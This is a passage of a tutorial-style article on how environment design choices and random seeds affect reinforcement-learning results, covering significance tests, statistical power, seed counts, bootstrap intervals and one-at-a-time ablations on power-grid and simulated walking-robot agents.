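# Testing which environment design decisions affect reinforcement-learning performance

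## Environment design decisions, random seeds and the basic statistics

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) that rates the result, and adjusts itself so that its later actions earn higher rewards. Everything outside the agent during training is its environment. The rules of chess supply most of the environment for a chess program, but engineers have to build one for a walking robot or a power grid. They must decide what the agent observes, what its outputs control, what earns a reward, when an attempt ends and which situations the agent practises on.

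Only some of these decisions affect how well the trained agent performs. Researchers find out which ones by experiment, but this is harder than it seems because training is partly random. An engineer who runs the same training twice in the same environment gets two different agents, and sometimes only one of them works.

### The training loop

In the optimal power flow problem, an agent sets the generators in a power grid to meet demand as cheaply as possible without overloading a line or pushing a voltage outside its permitted band. Conventional solvers can handle this, but they become very slow on more complex variants, which is a problem for real-time operation and for simulating millions of scenarios. In *A General Approach of Automated Environment Design*, Wolgast (2025) trained neural networks to solve the problem instead, since a trained network needs only a series of matrix multiplications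 to produce an answer.

During training, the environment picks a situation, such as a windy evening with a certain demand at each point of the grid. It gives the agent an observation, a list of numbers describing that situation. The agent's network turns the list into an action, which consists of one setting per generator (42 in the largest of Wolgast's test problems). The environment applies the settings, calculates the resulting power flows and voltages, and returns a reward. The reward is high if the power was cheap and every limit held, and lower otherwise. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

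An episode starts in a new situation and ends when the environment stops and picks another. A run is one complete training, with thousands or even millions of episodes. It produces a policy, the learned rule that maps observations to actions.

### The fixed problem and its representation

The grid, its limits and the price of power stay the same however one trains an agent. Wolgast therefore splits an environment into an immutable problem and an engineered design that represents it. A design decision, in this sense, changes only the representation. Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) make much the same distinction for robots in *Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*. They call putting the robot and its surroundings into a simulator modelling, and they call altering the simulated task afterwards to make it easier to learn shaping.

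If one design gives larger rewards than another, its agents collect more reward without being any better. Park and colleagues therefore train in the shaped environment and score the policy in an unshaped one. For the grid agent, the fair measure is the cost and the number of limits broken in situations held out for testing.

Wolgast sorts the decisions into five groups. One decision is whether to include voltages and line loads in the grid agent's observations. They add no information, because the power flowing in and out at each point of the grid determines all of them. But the limits apply to these quantities, and an agent that receives them doesn't have to learn to calculate them.

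An environment can interpret an agent's actions in different ways. For example, when light wind limits a wind turbine to half its rated power, the environment can treat the agent's output as a fraction of rated power and cap it at what the turbine can deliver. Outputs of 0.6 and 0.8 then have the same effect, so the agent learns nothing from choosing between them. Alternatively, the environment can treat the output as a fraction of the power currently available. Every output is then possible, but the same output produces different amounts of power at different times.

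The reward has to combine two aims, keeping the cost *J* low and avoiding broken limits, which incur a penalty *P* that grows with the violations. Wolgast and Nieße (2024), in *Learning the Optimal Power Flow*, found two formulas in common use. The first is −*J* − *P*. It lets the agent learn about both aims at once, but if the penalty is too mild, the agent may accept a small overload to get cheaper power. The second formula gives −*J* + *k* when all limits hold and −*P* when any is broken, with the constant *k* large enough that every permissible state should receive a higher reward than every impermissible one. This prevents the agent from trading violations for lower cost, but the agent learns nothing about cost until it finds settings that break no limit.

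An episode can have one action or several. With several, the agent can see that it has overloaded a line and correct the overload, but it must also learn to predict rewards further ahead, and it encounters fewer different situations in the same number of steps.

Another design decision is which training data to use, or more generally, which states episodes start in. Recorded demand and generation are realistic but scarce, and they include few holidays and little extreme weather. Random numbers are easy to generate in any quantity, but most of the grid states they produce would never arise.

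*FARL* (2026), which describes a pipeline for automating the design of both the environment and the learner, assigns observations, rewards, actions and termination to the environment. The experimenter chooses the learner's algorithm, optimizer and training budget separately. The discount factor, which sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one, is harder to classify. Many textbook definitions include it in the problem, but *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) points out that the best policy changes with it and treats it as part of the agent.

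### Why design decisions deserve tests

Most research on reinforcement learning holds the environment fixed and varies the algorithm. This makes sense for benchmarks, which have to be hard but solvable and the same for everyone. Applied projects, such as running a real grid, don't have to meet these requirements, and Wolgast and Nieße argue that they should use the simplest environment the problem allows. Park and colleagues report that roboticists already tend to leave the algorithm at its default settings and put their effort into the environment.

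Wolgast and Nieße tabulated nine projects, including one of their own, that had trained agents on the optimal power flow. Four trained on time series, three on uniformly random grid states and one on states drawn from a normal distribution, while one gave no information. Three added redundant observations and six did not. Six allowed several actions per episode and three allowed only one. Five added cost and penalty together, three left out the cost term until all limits were met, and one had no reward function of the usual kind. Only two of the nine projects made the same choices on all four points, so they can't all have picked the best design unless the choices don't matter.

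Even benchmarks are less fixed than their users assume. Many researchers test agents on old Atari games, and in some of these the player has several lives. An episode can end when the agent loses one life or only when the game is over. Castro found that this choice can change the measured performance a good deal, and that two of four widely used software libraries end the episode at a lost life by default.

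Park and colleagues removed hand-made choices one at a time from simulated robot tasks. A robot hand that scored 38,777 with all of them scored zero when a sparse reward replaced the detailed one, and 141,155 when it trained on a single goal. Differences that large are convincing without statistics. But for ANYmal, a four-legged robot, removing early termination only changed the score from −45 to −43. Early termination may do slight harm there, or it may have no effect and retraining the original design would have changed the score just as much.

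### Why two runs of one configuration differ

A configuration is one complete setting of all the design decisions under study. Two runs of the same configuration differ because the program draws random numbers throughout training. A formula generates these numbers from a starting number called the seed, so a different seed gives a different sequence.

Randomness enters training in several places. The network starts with random weights. The agent explores by sometimes trying a random action to see what happens. Many algorithms store past experience and learn from small random batches of it. The environment may also include random elements, such as weather or demand. Finally, many calculations on graphics processors differ slightly between runs, in the last decimal places, even with the same seed.

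Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested each source of randomness separately. They wrote a version of deep Q-learning, a standard algorithm, that let them control every source, and trained it on the Atari game Breakout. Five runs with every source held fixed gave identical results. They then let one source vary at a time, with five runs for each.

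| Source left free to vary | Standard deviation of the final score, as a share of the mean |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Order of sampled experience | 6.7% |
| Graphics processor | 12.4% |
| Exploration | 16.9% |
| Environment | 37.7% |
| Initial weights | 43.6% |

Five runs are too few to trust the ranking. Using each run's best score instead of its final one raises the figure for sampling order from 6.7% to 21.5%, largely because of one exceptional run. The graphics processor runs are especially informative because they started with the same weights and the same exploratory moves. For tens of thousands of steps, rounding errors did not change the agents' actions. Then one agent chose a different action from another, collected different experience and learned from it, and the two diverged permanently. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect.

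*Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) suggests that fixing the initial weights would not remove most of the variation between runs, even though the table shows that varying them alone produces a wide spread. On simulated control tasks, the scores of paired runs that shared their initial network and first experience, but differed in everything else, were hardly correlated. The two findings are consistent if almost any small difference between runs is enough to grow into a large one. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) found an extreme version of this in neural networks generally, where changing one initial weight by the smallest amount the machine can represent produced nearly as much variability as all other sources combined.

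Fixing every source of randomness at once makes a run reproducible on one machine. But it only repeats a single draw, so it doesn't show what another seed would have given, which a comparison of designs depends on.

### Seed spread, wobble and evaluation noise

The seed spread is the standard deviation of the final score across runs of one configuration with different seeds. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposes separate measures for this variation and two other kinds that are easy to confuse with it.

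An agent's scores fluctuate within a single run. When tested after every stretch of training, it improves, slips back and recovers. This fluctuation is separate from the spread between seeds. In Nagarajan and colleagues' fully controlled runs, all five learning curves coincided exactly, yet the shared curve zigzagged more than the averaged curves of the other groups.

Evaluation also adds noise, because a trained policy can be tested on only a limited number of episodes. *Let's Play Again* (2019) documented how widely the scores of a single trained Atari agent can vary. Studies usually reduce this noise by averaging over many episodes. Nagarajan's study used 100 test episodes per agent, and *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that must respect safety limits, used 128. Trials on physical robots are expensive, which makes the noise harder to average away.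 *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), which studied robot arms that learn by imitating people rather than from rewards, measured variation both between training seeds and between repeat tests of the same model. For one learning method, the seeds differed no more than would be expected by chance. For another, in one set of conditions, results from separately trained models varied 3.0 times as much as independent draws would, but repeat tests of the same model already varied 2.2 times as much as independent draws.

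In a comparison of two configurations, only independent runs count as replicates. As an invented example, suppose the true hourly cost of grid agents from one configuration varies with a standard deviation of 6 euros, and any one agent's cost varies between test episodes with a standard deviation of 20 euros. Averaging 100 episodes estimates one agent's true cost with a standard error of 20/√100 = 2 euros, and averaging 10,000 reduces that to 0.2 euros. However long the test, though, that agent's average will still differ from the configuration's average by about 6 euros. Testing ten agents for 100 episodes each takes 1,000 episodes instead of 10,000 and reduces the error to √((6² + 2²)/10) = 2 euros.

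*Why2Speak* (2026) shows how a single seed can mislead. It compared two training objectives, one rewarding accuracy and one rewarding faithful reasoning, on a score called the dependence gap, with three seeds for each. The accuracy objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and each result was statistically significant against that run's own controls. A researcher who ran only the second seed would have reported a reliable negative effect, and one who ran only the third would have reported a reliable positive effect. Either result would have been correct for that trained model, but would not have supported a conclusion about the objective.

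A standard deviation can mislead as well. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms 100 times on each of 59 control tasks. A statistical test ruled out a bell curve for about 68% of the resulting sets of scores, which included lopsided and two-peaked distributions. On a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, 30% of one algorithm's runs failed, but their scores fell below the band of one standard deviation around the mean. Looking at the individual runs before relying on a summary can reveal such failures.

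### Null hypothesis, p-value, power and confidence interval

In an invented example, an engineer trains four grid agents with line loads among their observations and four without, and records how many euros per hour each spends above the cheapest possible solution. The excess is 10, 12, 13 and 15 euros for the agents with line loads, and 13, 15, 16 and 18 for those without. The averages are 12.5 and 15.5, so line loads seem to save 3 euros per hour.

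The null hypothesis is that the decision has no effect. If that is true, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary, and the engineer can shuffle them. There are 70 ways to divide eight scores into two groups of four, and 10 of them produce a gap of at least 3 euros in either direction. The p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the decision had no effect, is therefore 10/70, or about 0.14. This is called a permutation test, and Chan and colleagues use a version of it to compare algorithms.

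A result is significant when its p-value falls below a threshold fixed in advance, usually 0.05, so this result, at 0.14, is not. The calculation assumed that line loads have no effect, so the 0.14 can't also measure the probability that they are useless. This is an easy mistake to make, and Chan and colleagues' description of a p-value as the "probability that the methods are in fact indistinguishable" encourages it.

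A false positive is a significant result for a decision that has no effect. With a threshold of 0.05, this happens up to one time in twenty, so an engineer who tests twenty such decisions should expect about one to look useful. A false negative is a failure to detect a real effect, and power is the probability of avoiding that failure for an effect of a given size. If line loads truly save 3 euros and the seed spread is about 2.1, as in the sample, the common t-test with four runs per design has a power of about 40%, so the engineer would miss the saving about six times in ten. The number of seeds needed for higher power depends on the size of the effect relative to the seed spread.

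A confidence interval is more informative than a verdict of significant or not. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual formula for the average of *n* runs: the sample mean plus or minus *t* · *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation across the runs. The multiplier *t* corrects for estimating *s* from the same few runs. At the 95% level it is 4.303 for three runs, 2.262 for ten and 1.962 for a thousand. For the difference between the two grid designs, the corresponding interval runs from −0.6 to 6.6 euros, so line loads might cost slightly more, or save about twice what the averages suggest. Over many repetitions of the study, 95% of such intervals would contain the true difference.

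The confidence interval often shaded around a published learning curve shows uncertainty about the average, but readers mistake it for the spread of the runs. As runs accumulate, the interval shrinks towards zero, while the measured spread settles at its true value. With few runs, even a narrow interval can mislead. Patterson and colleagues describe an algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of its runs on a simple navigation task. Ten runs have about a 60% chance of including no failures, in which case both the average and the interval around it look better than they should.

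### Dominance and the Pareto front

So far each run has had one score, but the grid agent has two: cost and broken limits. A design that improves one may worsen the other. Here are four invented configurations, with lower numbers better in both columns.

| Configuration | Cost above the optimum (euros per hour) | Situations with a broken limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8% |
| B | 14 | 3% |
| C | 16 | 5% |
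| D | 25 | 1% |

One configuration dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is cheaper and breaks fewer limits. There are no other cases of dominance in the table: A is cheaper than B but breaks more limits, and D breaks the fewest limits but costs the most. A, B and D therefore form the Pareto front, the set of configurations that no other configuration dominates. Choosing among them requires judging how much a broken limit matters relative to cost, which can't be determined from the measurements.

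Some researchers make that judgement beforehand. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if it commits fewer than 25 safety violations per episode, then compare the safe policies on reward alone. By the same rule, a grid operator who tolerated broken limits in at most 4% of situations would choose B.

Seeds matter as much here as they do with one score. If each row of the table came from a single run, retraining C might well give 13 euros and 2%, and C would replace B on the front.

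## How many seeds a comparison of two designs needs

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Yet none of the deep reinforcement-learning papers they reviewed, including their own, had used more than five seeds. Some papers reported the average of only their best runs, which inflates any method's results. If scores are normally distributed, the best five of ten runs average about 0.7 standard deviations above the true mean.

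*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) relates the number of seeds to the risks of a false positive and a false negative. Its opening example compares two sets of runs on Half-Cheetah, a simulated robot that learns to run. Each set used five seeds, and both came from the same program. Two standard tests still found a significant difference between the sets, one of them with a p-value of 0.031.

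The statistics for comparing two algorithms also apply to comparing two designs of an environment, because in both cases the experimenter compares two sets of final scores.

### Welch's t-test

The p-value of 0.031 came from Welch's t-test, which Colas and colleagues recommend for such comparisons. It divides the difference between the two average scores by an estimate of how much that difference varies by chance:

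t = (x̄₁ − x̄₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

For each design, x̄ is the average score, s the standard deviation across runs and n the number of runs. Seeds alone rarely produce a t far from zero. How far is far enough depends on the degrees of freedom, ν, which grow with the number of runs:

ν ≈ (s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)² / [(s₁²/n₁)²/(n₁ − 1) + (s₂²/n₂)²/(n₂ − 1)]

In the invented example, the four grid agents that observe line loads had an average excess cost of 12.5 euros per hour, and the four that don't had an average of 15.5. Both groups had a standard deviation of 2.08. The absolute value of Welch's t statistic is therefore 3/√(4.33/4 + 4.33/4) = 2.04, with 6 degrees of freedom. This is below the threshold of 2.45 for significance at the 0.05 level, so the saving is not significant under Welch's test, as was also the case under the permutation test.

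Welch's test assumes that the runs are independent and typical of what each design produces, and that the scores form roughly a bell curve. The older two-sample t-test also assumes that both designs have the same seed spread. Welch's test suits design decisions because it doesn't make that assumption, and a change to the environment can make training more erratic as well as change the average score.

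### Small samples and failed assumptions

The assumption that scores follow a bell curve is doubtful, as Tanaka and Mahmood's results on 59 control tasks showed. To measure how much this matters, Colas and colleagues took 42 runs of a single algorithm, repeatedly drew two groups at random and tested the difference between them. Every significant result was a false positive, because all the runs came from the same algorithm. With five runs per group, Welch's test produced false positives slightly more often than the expected 5% of the time. A test based on bootstrap intervals, described below, produced them about 10% of the time. Colas and colleagues suggest that Welch's test exceeded 5% because the distribution of scores had two peaks, and they advise a significance threshold stricter than 0.05.

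Small samples also make it harder to plan how many runs an experiment needs. That number depends on the seed spread, which experimenters usually estimate from a small pilot. With five runs, the estimate is 6% too low on average, and about one pilot in six underestimates the spread by 40% or more. Suppose the true effect is 0.9 times the seed spread. Colas and colleagues calculate that 17 runs per group would detect it 80% of the time, but that an experimenter whose pilot estimate was 40% too low would plan only 7. With 7 runs per group, the experiment would detect the effect a little under half the time. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot, and more runs in the main experiment than the calculated number.

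A second Half-Cheetah experiment shows a false negative. Colas and colleagues compared two ways of making an agent explore: adding noise to its actions and adding noise to its network's parameters. Five runs of each gave average scores of 3,523 and 4,905, and Welch's test returned a p-value of 0.1. An experimenter who stopped there might have concluded that the choice didn't matter. But they calculated that five runs per method would miss a true difference of that size 51% of the time, compared with 19% for ten runs. With ten runs each, the difference was significant.

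These figures are somewhat optimistic. They assume a one-sided test, which can detect a difference in only one direction and so has a lower threshold. A two-sided test would need about 13 runs per method for 80% power. The calculation also treats the difference seen in the pilot as the true difference, although it comes from the same five noisy runs. It is safer to choose enough runs to detect the smallest difference that would change the decision.

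### The formula for seeds per design

A short formula gives the number of seeds needed if both designs have the same standard deviation σ across seeds, both get *n* runs, and the averages follow a bell curve. The average of *n* runs has a standard error of σ/√*n*. The difference between two such averages has a larger standard error, σ√(2/*n*).

A two-sided test at the 0.05 level finds a difference significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true effect is Δ, the observed differences scatter around Δ, and 80% of them lie above the point 0.84 standard errors below it. Power therefore reaches 80% when that point coincides with the threshold:

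Δ − 0.84 · σ√(2/*n*) = 1.96 · σ√(2/*n*)

Solving for *n* gives

*n* = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ² ≈ 15.7 · (σ/Δ)²

The 1.96 is the *z* value for significance, and the 0.84 is the one for power. For 90% power, the 0.84 becomes 1.28, which raises the 15.7 to about 21.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, applies this formula to language models that learn from rewards a program can check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. In Verma's experiments the seed spread was about 0.05, or five percentage points. At 80% power, this gives:

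| True gain | Seeds per design | Runs for both designs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 16 | 32 |
| 3 points | 44 | 88 |
| 2 points | 99 | 198 |

Detecting an effect half as large with the same reliability takes four times as many seeds, because the standard error must also be half as large and it shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. Detecting a gain of 2.5 points would therefore take 63 seeds per design, and detecting a gain of 1 point would take nearly 400.

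Verma notes that many published gains are around two points and rest on one to three seeds. With a spread of five points, three seeds per design would detect even a true five-point gain only about one time in six. If the sample showed that same spread, the observed gap would have to exceed 11 points to be significant, so an experimenter who got a significant result would probably report more than twice the true gain. In one caption, Verma calls a five-point gain defensible at three seeds, but the formula and table above it both require 16.

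The other way to need fewer seeds is to reduce the spread, which has a large effect because σ is squared in the formula. Verma compared training in a standard 16-bit format with training with the model's weights compressed to 4 bits. The compressed version had about a third of the spread across seeds, which cut the seeds needed for one comparison from 56 to about 7. A larger test set can also reduce the measured spread, because part of that spread is evaluation noise. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, Verma puts the 95% margin of error at 16 points with 36 questions and 4.4 points with 500.

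The formula treats σ as known. When the experimenter estimates σ from the same runs, the t-test has a higher threshold, and the number of seeds needed rises by about one, from 16 to 17 for Verma's five-point gain. For the grid engineer, who hopes to detect a saving of 3 euros with a seed spread of 2.08, it rises from 8 runs per design to 9.

### Interquartile means and bootstrap intervals

One failed run can inflate the measured spread enough to hide a real effect. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), by Agarwal and colleagues, proposed summarizing results with the interquartile mean, which resists such outliers by averaging only the middle half of the scores.

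Suppose eight grid agents have excess costs of 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 13, 14 and 60 euros per hour. Their mean is 18.1 euros, which is well above seven of the values and far below the eighth. The interquartile mean is the average of 12, 12, 13 and 13, or 12.5 euros. It would still be 12.5 euros if the failed agent had cost 15 euros instead of 60, so comparing interquartile means can't distinguish a design that fails one time in eight from one that never fails.

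Patterson and colleagues object to using the interquartile mean to save runs, because it drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and can hide rare failures. They tested deep Q-learning (DQN) on simple tasks and found rare but catastrophic failures in nearly all of them. Some agents steering a lunar lander flew away from the landing site, and some agents in a cliff-walking task learned to jump off the cliff immediately. When an agent controls a power grid, failures like these may matter more than the typical score.

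They find the interquartile mean more useful across many tasks, which they report was its original purpose. In the Atari collection, nearly all agents master Pong and fail at Montezuma's Revenge, and such extremes can dominate an ordinary average. The interquartile mean discards them, so the comparison depends on games where the agents differ.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommended reporting intervals, because they considered the uncertainty from a few runs too large to ignore. They calculated them with the bootstrap. A computer draws *n* scores at random from the original *n*, allowing repeats, and calculates their summary. It does this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. To compare two designs, it resamples each design's runs separately and records the difference between their summaries. In a stratified bootstrap, it resamples within each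 task, so every task keeps its original number of runs.

The bootstrap assumes that the sample resembles the population, though not that scores follow a bell curve. Three runs of one task are too few to meet that assumption. There are 27 equally likely ways to draw three scores from three with replacement. One draw contains only the lowest score and another only the highest, each with a probability of 3.7%. This exceeds the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at either end, so the interval for the mean stretches from the worst run to the best. If the scores are symmetrically distributed, the true mean has a one-in-eight chance of lying below all three runs and the same chance of lying above them. The nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

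With three runs, the interquartile mean of a single task isn't much use, because it leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores, and a quarter of three runs is less than one run. Pooling many tasks means the average is taken over more scores, although each task still contributes only three.

Patterson and colleagues use the bootstrap by default and switch to intervals based on the t-distribution when the scores look roughly normally distributed. Colas and colleagues prefer Welch's test and advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The choice depends largely on the number of runs. On the navigation task where DQN failed in about 5% of runs, Patterson and colleagues found that both kinds of interval could be misleading with ten runs, while about 20 runs were enough for accurate bootstrap intervals. They also tried a much more conservative interval, the sample Bernstein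 bound, which contained the true mean with ten runs. However, detecting a difference between DQN and another algorithm took as many as 1,000 runs with this bound, compared with 30 for the bootstrap.

### Sharing seeds between designs

An experimenter can train both designs with the same list of seeds and analyse the difference within each pair. If a seed raises or lowers both scores, the shared effect cancels out. The standard error of the average difference becomes σ√(2(1 − ρ)/*n*), where ρ is the correlation between the paired scores. Pairing therefore multiplies the number of seeds needed by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce Verma's 99 seeds to about 50, while a correlation of zero would leave the number unchanged.

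To benefit from pairing, the experimenter has to test the paired differences, either with a paired t-test or with a permutation test that flips their signs. Welch's test doesn't use the pairing because it treats the two groups as unrelated. But five pairs have only 4 degrees of freedom, compared with up to 8 for two separate groups of five, so pairing raises the threshold for t at the 0.05 level from about 2.31 to 2.78. If the scores are uncorrelated, this makes a small study slightly less likely to detect a real difference.

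Correlations are likely to be low in deep reinforcement learning because small differences between runs tend to grow, and a design decision introduces a difference from the start. If one design adds line loads to the grid agent's observations, its network needs more inputs, so the same seed no longer produces the same initial weights. Even when the initial networks match, two agents that receive different rewards soon act differently and collect different experience.

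*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) offers a rare check on whether running both designs on the same seeds narrows the interval for their difference. It used the same 50 seeds to compare an agent that had to infer a hidden cause in its environment with one that could observe the cause from the start. In a simulated medical treatment, the agents' average scores were 83.6 and 83.7, each with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.15. Unrelated runs would give an interval of about ±0.2 for the difference, and the paired analysis also gave ±0.2. In a simulated traffic system, pairing narrowed the interval from an expected ±0.4 to ±0.3, though rounding could account for part of that. Pairing helped little even though these agents stored their estimates in tables and had no random network weights.

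Sharing test situations is safer than sharing training seeds, and can be done with or without it. Corazza and colleagues evaluated every trained policy on the same 50 episodes, so no policy could score higher because its episodes were easier. A grid engineer can likewise test both designs on the same held-out evenings. This removes some evaluation noise but not the variation from training.

### How quickly intervals narrow

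Tomilin and colleagues built their safety benchmark, CRAX, to run on graphics processors, which made it fast enough to measure the effect of additional seeds directly. They trained eight algorithms 20 times on the easiest version of each of eight tasks. They then calculated the 95% interval around the average final score for different numbers of seeds and expressed its half-width as a percentage of that average. The figures below combine all the algorithms and tasks, and cover both reward and safety violations.

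| Seeds | Average half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

The half-width varied widely between tasks. At ten seeds, it was around 5% on two tasks in which a simple rolling agent had to reach goals or travel in a circle. It was around 30% on Point Push, where the same agent pushes a block, and on two tasks with walking robots. Even with 20 seeds, the half-width was about 30% on the hardest tasks, where agents sometimes failed to learn anything useful.

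On Point Push and on Reacher Reach, a robot-arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results and the next 17 varied more. An experimenter who stopped at three could not have known this from the interval. Point Push is a particular problem for anyone who adds seeds only when the results look noisy, because its first three results looked consistent even though it turned out to be among the noisiest tasks.

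Tomilin and colleagues conclude that seeds beyond the fifth bring little improvement on most tasks, and they use ten. This is reasonable advice for a benchmark with a limited budget, but the interval may still be too wide to compare two designs, even when another seed would barely narrow it. If each design's score has a margin of 22%, the comparison can't reliably detect a 10% improvement.

Faster training makes it practical to run more seeds. On CRAX, one run of a standard algorithm on Reacher Reach takes 13 minutes on one graphics processor, so the 198 runs that Verma's two-point gain would require could finish in less than two days. Few people could afford that many runs of a large language model.

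### Ranking algorithms and testing one decision

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that reliable benchmarking usually takes too much computation to serve as the main evidence for a new algorithm. They surveyed the reinforcement-learning papers at NeurIPS 2022 and found that 131 of the 144 that weren't purely theoretical compared performance on benchmarks. Only 51 included experiments designed to explain how an algorithm worked.

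To find out how many seeds a ranking needs, one paper ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small, classic tasks, about 334,000 times per combination. The resulting scores closely approximated the true distribution. The paper then drew 1,000 simulated studies from these scores at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds per combination, and checked which algorithms each study could tell apart.

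Jordan and colleagues combined the tasks into one score in two ways. One gave every task equal weight, and the other chose the weights adversarially, so that no algorithm could come first just because the weights favoured it. At 100 seeds, the bootstrap intervals had an average width of 0.150 with equal weights and 0.183 with adversarial ones, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of seeds. In smaller studies, the intervals also missed the true value too often. They advise against trusting bootstrap intervals in general benchmarks with fewer than 100 seeds per combination. Influential papers have often used one, three or five seeds, so they estimate that meeting this standard would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computing.

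They propose replacing rankings with more of what they call scientific testing, which means running controlled experiments to find out how or why a method works. Their example tests exploration in a small grid of four rooms, where one goal gives a reward of 5 and a more distant one gives 10. One method gave the agent a bonus for actions it had rarely tried. Another started episodes in places it had rarely visited. They calculated the return each agent's learned policy would get from every position in the grid and measured how far these returns were from the best achievable ones, rather than only checking which agent scored highest. After 100 runs per method, they found that the exploration methods, and changing the starting places in particular, improved behaviour over a larger part of the grid. None of the methods came close to the optimum, which raised a new question about the learning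 rate.

Where episodes start is part of the environment, so this experiment tested a design decision. It took 100 runs per method on a tiny problem, and Jordan and colleagues accept that scientific testing doesn't guarantee easier statistics. Scientific testing does let experimenters choose a question that fits their budget. If they can do only one long run, they can freeze the agent partway through, train it briefly under each of several methods from that point, and compare the changes. The answer applies to that run, and other seeds might give a different one.

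The case against ranking is convincing, but the figure of hundreds or thousands of seeds doesn't apply to testing a single design decision. Eight algorithms form 28 pairs, and a full ranking has to separate even the closest pair, whose gap may be tiny. The number of seeds needed grows with the inverse square of that gap. An engineer testing one decision can choose in advance Δ, the smallest difference the study must detect. If a saving below 3 euros per hour wouldn't justify changing the grid agent's observations, the study doesn't need enough seeds to detect a saving of 50 cents per hour.

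Jordan and colleagues also corrected for all 112 combinations of algorithm and task, and counted two algorithms as different only if their intervals did not overlap. For the same gap between two algorithms and the same spread across seeds, these two rules alone require about four times as many seeds as a single test at the 0.05 level with the same power. An engineer needs some correction when testing many decisions, such as twenty, but not when testing a single decision fixed before training.

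A ranking is also meant to hold beyond the tasks and settings of the study, and more seeds can't ensure that. On Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues lowered one setting of the learner, a limit on how far each update can move the policy, from 0.3 to 0.1. Three algorithms that had earned rewards between 25 and 34 rose to about 81, overtaking another algorithm that had scored higher. A test of one design decision can hold such settings fixed and attribute the difference in scores to the design, but only for the learner it used.

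## Changing one decision at a time: walking robots and power grids

The simplest way to find out which design decisions matter is to change them one at a time. The experimenter chooses a complete hand-made configuration, called the baseline design, and trains agents in it with several seeds. They then change only one decision, train again with the same number of seeds and compare the scores. They undo that change before testing the next decision. Park and colleagues used this method when they removed hand-made choices from their robot tasks.

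Any difference between the averages must then come from the changed decision or from the seeds, which makes the results easy to interpret. The method also needs far fewer configurations than testing every combination. For ten decisions with two options each, it needs 11 instead of 1,024.

One drawback is that every comparison relies on the same baseline runs. If those runs happen to go well, every alternative looks worse than it is. Giving the baseline extra runs reduces the problem. With nine alternatives, the comparisons are most precise when the baseline gets three times (the square root of nine) as many runs as each alternative. Splitting about 100 runs this way, with 25 for the baseline and 8 for each alternative, narrows the margin of error by about 9% compared with giving the baseline and each alternative ten runs.

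### Simulated walking robots

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, applied the method to simulated robots that learn to move forward. Of these robots, Hopper has one leg, Walker2D has two and Ant has four. HalfCheetah is a flat running robot with a front and a back leg, and Humanoid has 17 joints. In the standard versions of these tasks, which come with the physics simulator PyBullet, the reward increases with forward speed and decreases with effort, collisions and joints pushed to their limits. The robot also earns a constant bonus for every step in which it has not fallen.

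The agents learned with TD3, a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose actions and others to predict future reward. Reda and colleagues trained each configuration ten times, using the same ten seeds for every configuration, and averaged the results into a learning curve. They reported no statistical tests, and their one table of results gives averages without a measure of spread.

Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020), in *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, trained TD3 ten times on each of four of the same robots. Their standard errors give a rough estimate of the seed spread, about 210 points for HalfCheetah and Walker2D, 350 for Hopper and 880 for Ant. With ten runs per design, the gap between two averages must exceed about 0.94 seed spreads to be significant at the 0.05 level.

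These thresholds are approximate because the spread across seeds depends on settings that differed somewhat between the two studies. For example, when Raffin and colleagues made TD3's exploration smoother, Ant's seed spread fell from 880 points to about 110.

#### Starting poses

By default, every episode starts from almost the same pose, with each joint angle between −0.1 and 0.1. Reda and colleagues widened this range to a fraction κ of each joint's full range of motion, so at κ = 1 a joint could start at any angle it can reach.

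Walker2D agents trained from the default pose averaged 2,459 points when tested from it, but only 9.78 when tested at κ = 1. Part of that drop comes from the much harder test, on which even agents trained at κ = 1 averaged only 585. Both groups faced the same test, so the gap between 585 and 9.78 is the effect of the training design. The table gives the same comparison for all four robots, along with how large the gap would have to be to be significant if scores varied across seeds as much as they did for Raffin and colleagues.

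| Robot, tested at κ = 1 | Trained at κ = 1 | Trained from the default pose | Gap | Gap needed for significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | 585 | 10 | 575 | 200 |
| Ant | 3,139 | 1,647 | 1,492 | 830 |
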